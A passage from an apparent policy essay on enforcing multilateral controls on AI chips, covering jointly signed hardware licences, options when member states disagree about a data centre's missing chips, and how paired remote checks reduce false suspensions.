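If a chip needs a joint signature to run, silence from a required signer has the same effect as a refusal, because the chip can only check whether a signature is present, not whether anyone objected. Engineers could instead design a chip to run until it received a signed objection, but a dishonest owner would keep the objection from reaching it.

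Members could still use non-objection by handling it outside the chip. They would send objections to a joint office, which would sign a licence renewal if none had arrived by the deadline. A slow ministry could then not hold up a data centre's renewal, but the office would hold the signing key for every chip, and each member would have to trust it. Members could reduce the risk of relying on one office by requiring signatures from any three of five regional offices. They could also let chips run for a month after a licence expired, which would allow time to correct mistakes but would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

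### Who acts when the committee is divided?

Suppose an inspection shows that 100 of the 10,000 chips have disappeared from the Malaysian data centre, and the operator can't explain why. Three of the five states want to punish it, one suspects an error and one wants to keep selling. The result depends on what the members agreed beforehand:

| Response | Who must act | Result if members disagree | Main danger |
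|---|---|---|---|
| National penalties | Any state with jurisdiction | Some states punish, others don't | Selective enforcement |
| Collective decision | The committee, by consensus | Nothing happens | A member protects its buyer |
| Automatic suspension | An office that confirms the violation | Sales stay suspended | A false alarm |

National penalties are the most developed enforcement option because they already exist. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, as it did in the Super Micro case. But American prosecutors must usually have a foreign suspect extradited, and a government that wanted the diversion to happen is unlikely to agree. Other members might also suspect the United States of pursuing foreign companies more eagerly than its own.

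A collective decision would carry more authority but would often come too late. The North Korea committee could not order a halt to oil deliveries unless the countries supplying the oil agreed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could also block a collective response to its own violation.

Automatic suspension avoids this by changing the default. Once an independent office confirmed a gap of, say, 1%, shipments to that operator would stop until the members agreed to resume them. A state that wanted to keep selling might then attack the office's findings or try to keep the post of director empty, so members would have to protect the office as well as the rule.

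The suspension must not follow from a single alarm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 data centres divert chips, and that a remote check catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 19 data centres that divert chips and 49 that don't, so 72% of the suspensions would be unjust. If suspension also required a positive result from a second, independent check of equal accuracy, about 18 diverting data centres and two or three honest ones would be suspended. A remote check could therefore trigger an inspection within days, and the inspection could trigger the suspension.

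The first penalty could also be limited to new shipments. An operator wrongly accused of losing 100 chips would lose its next order while it found the missing records, but its other 9,900 chips would keep serving customers. A hardware licence that expired during the dispute would stop all 9,900, even if the members had not found the operator at fault.
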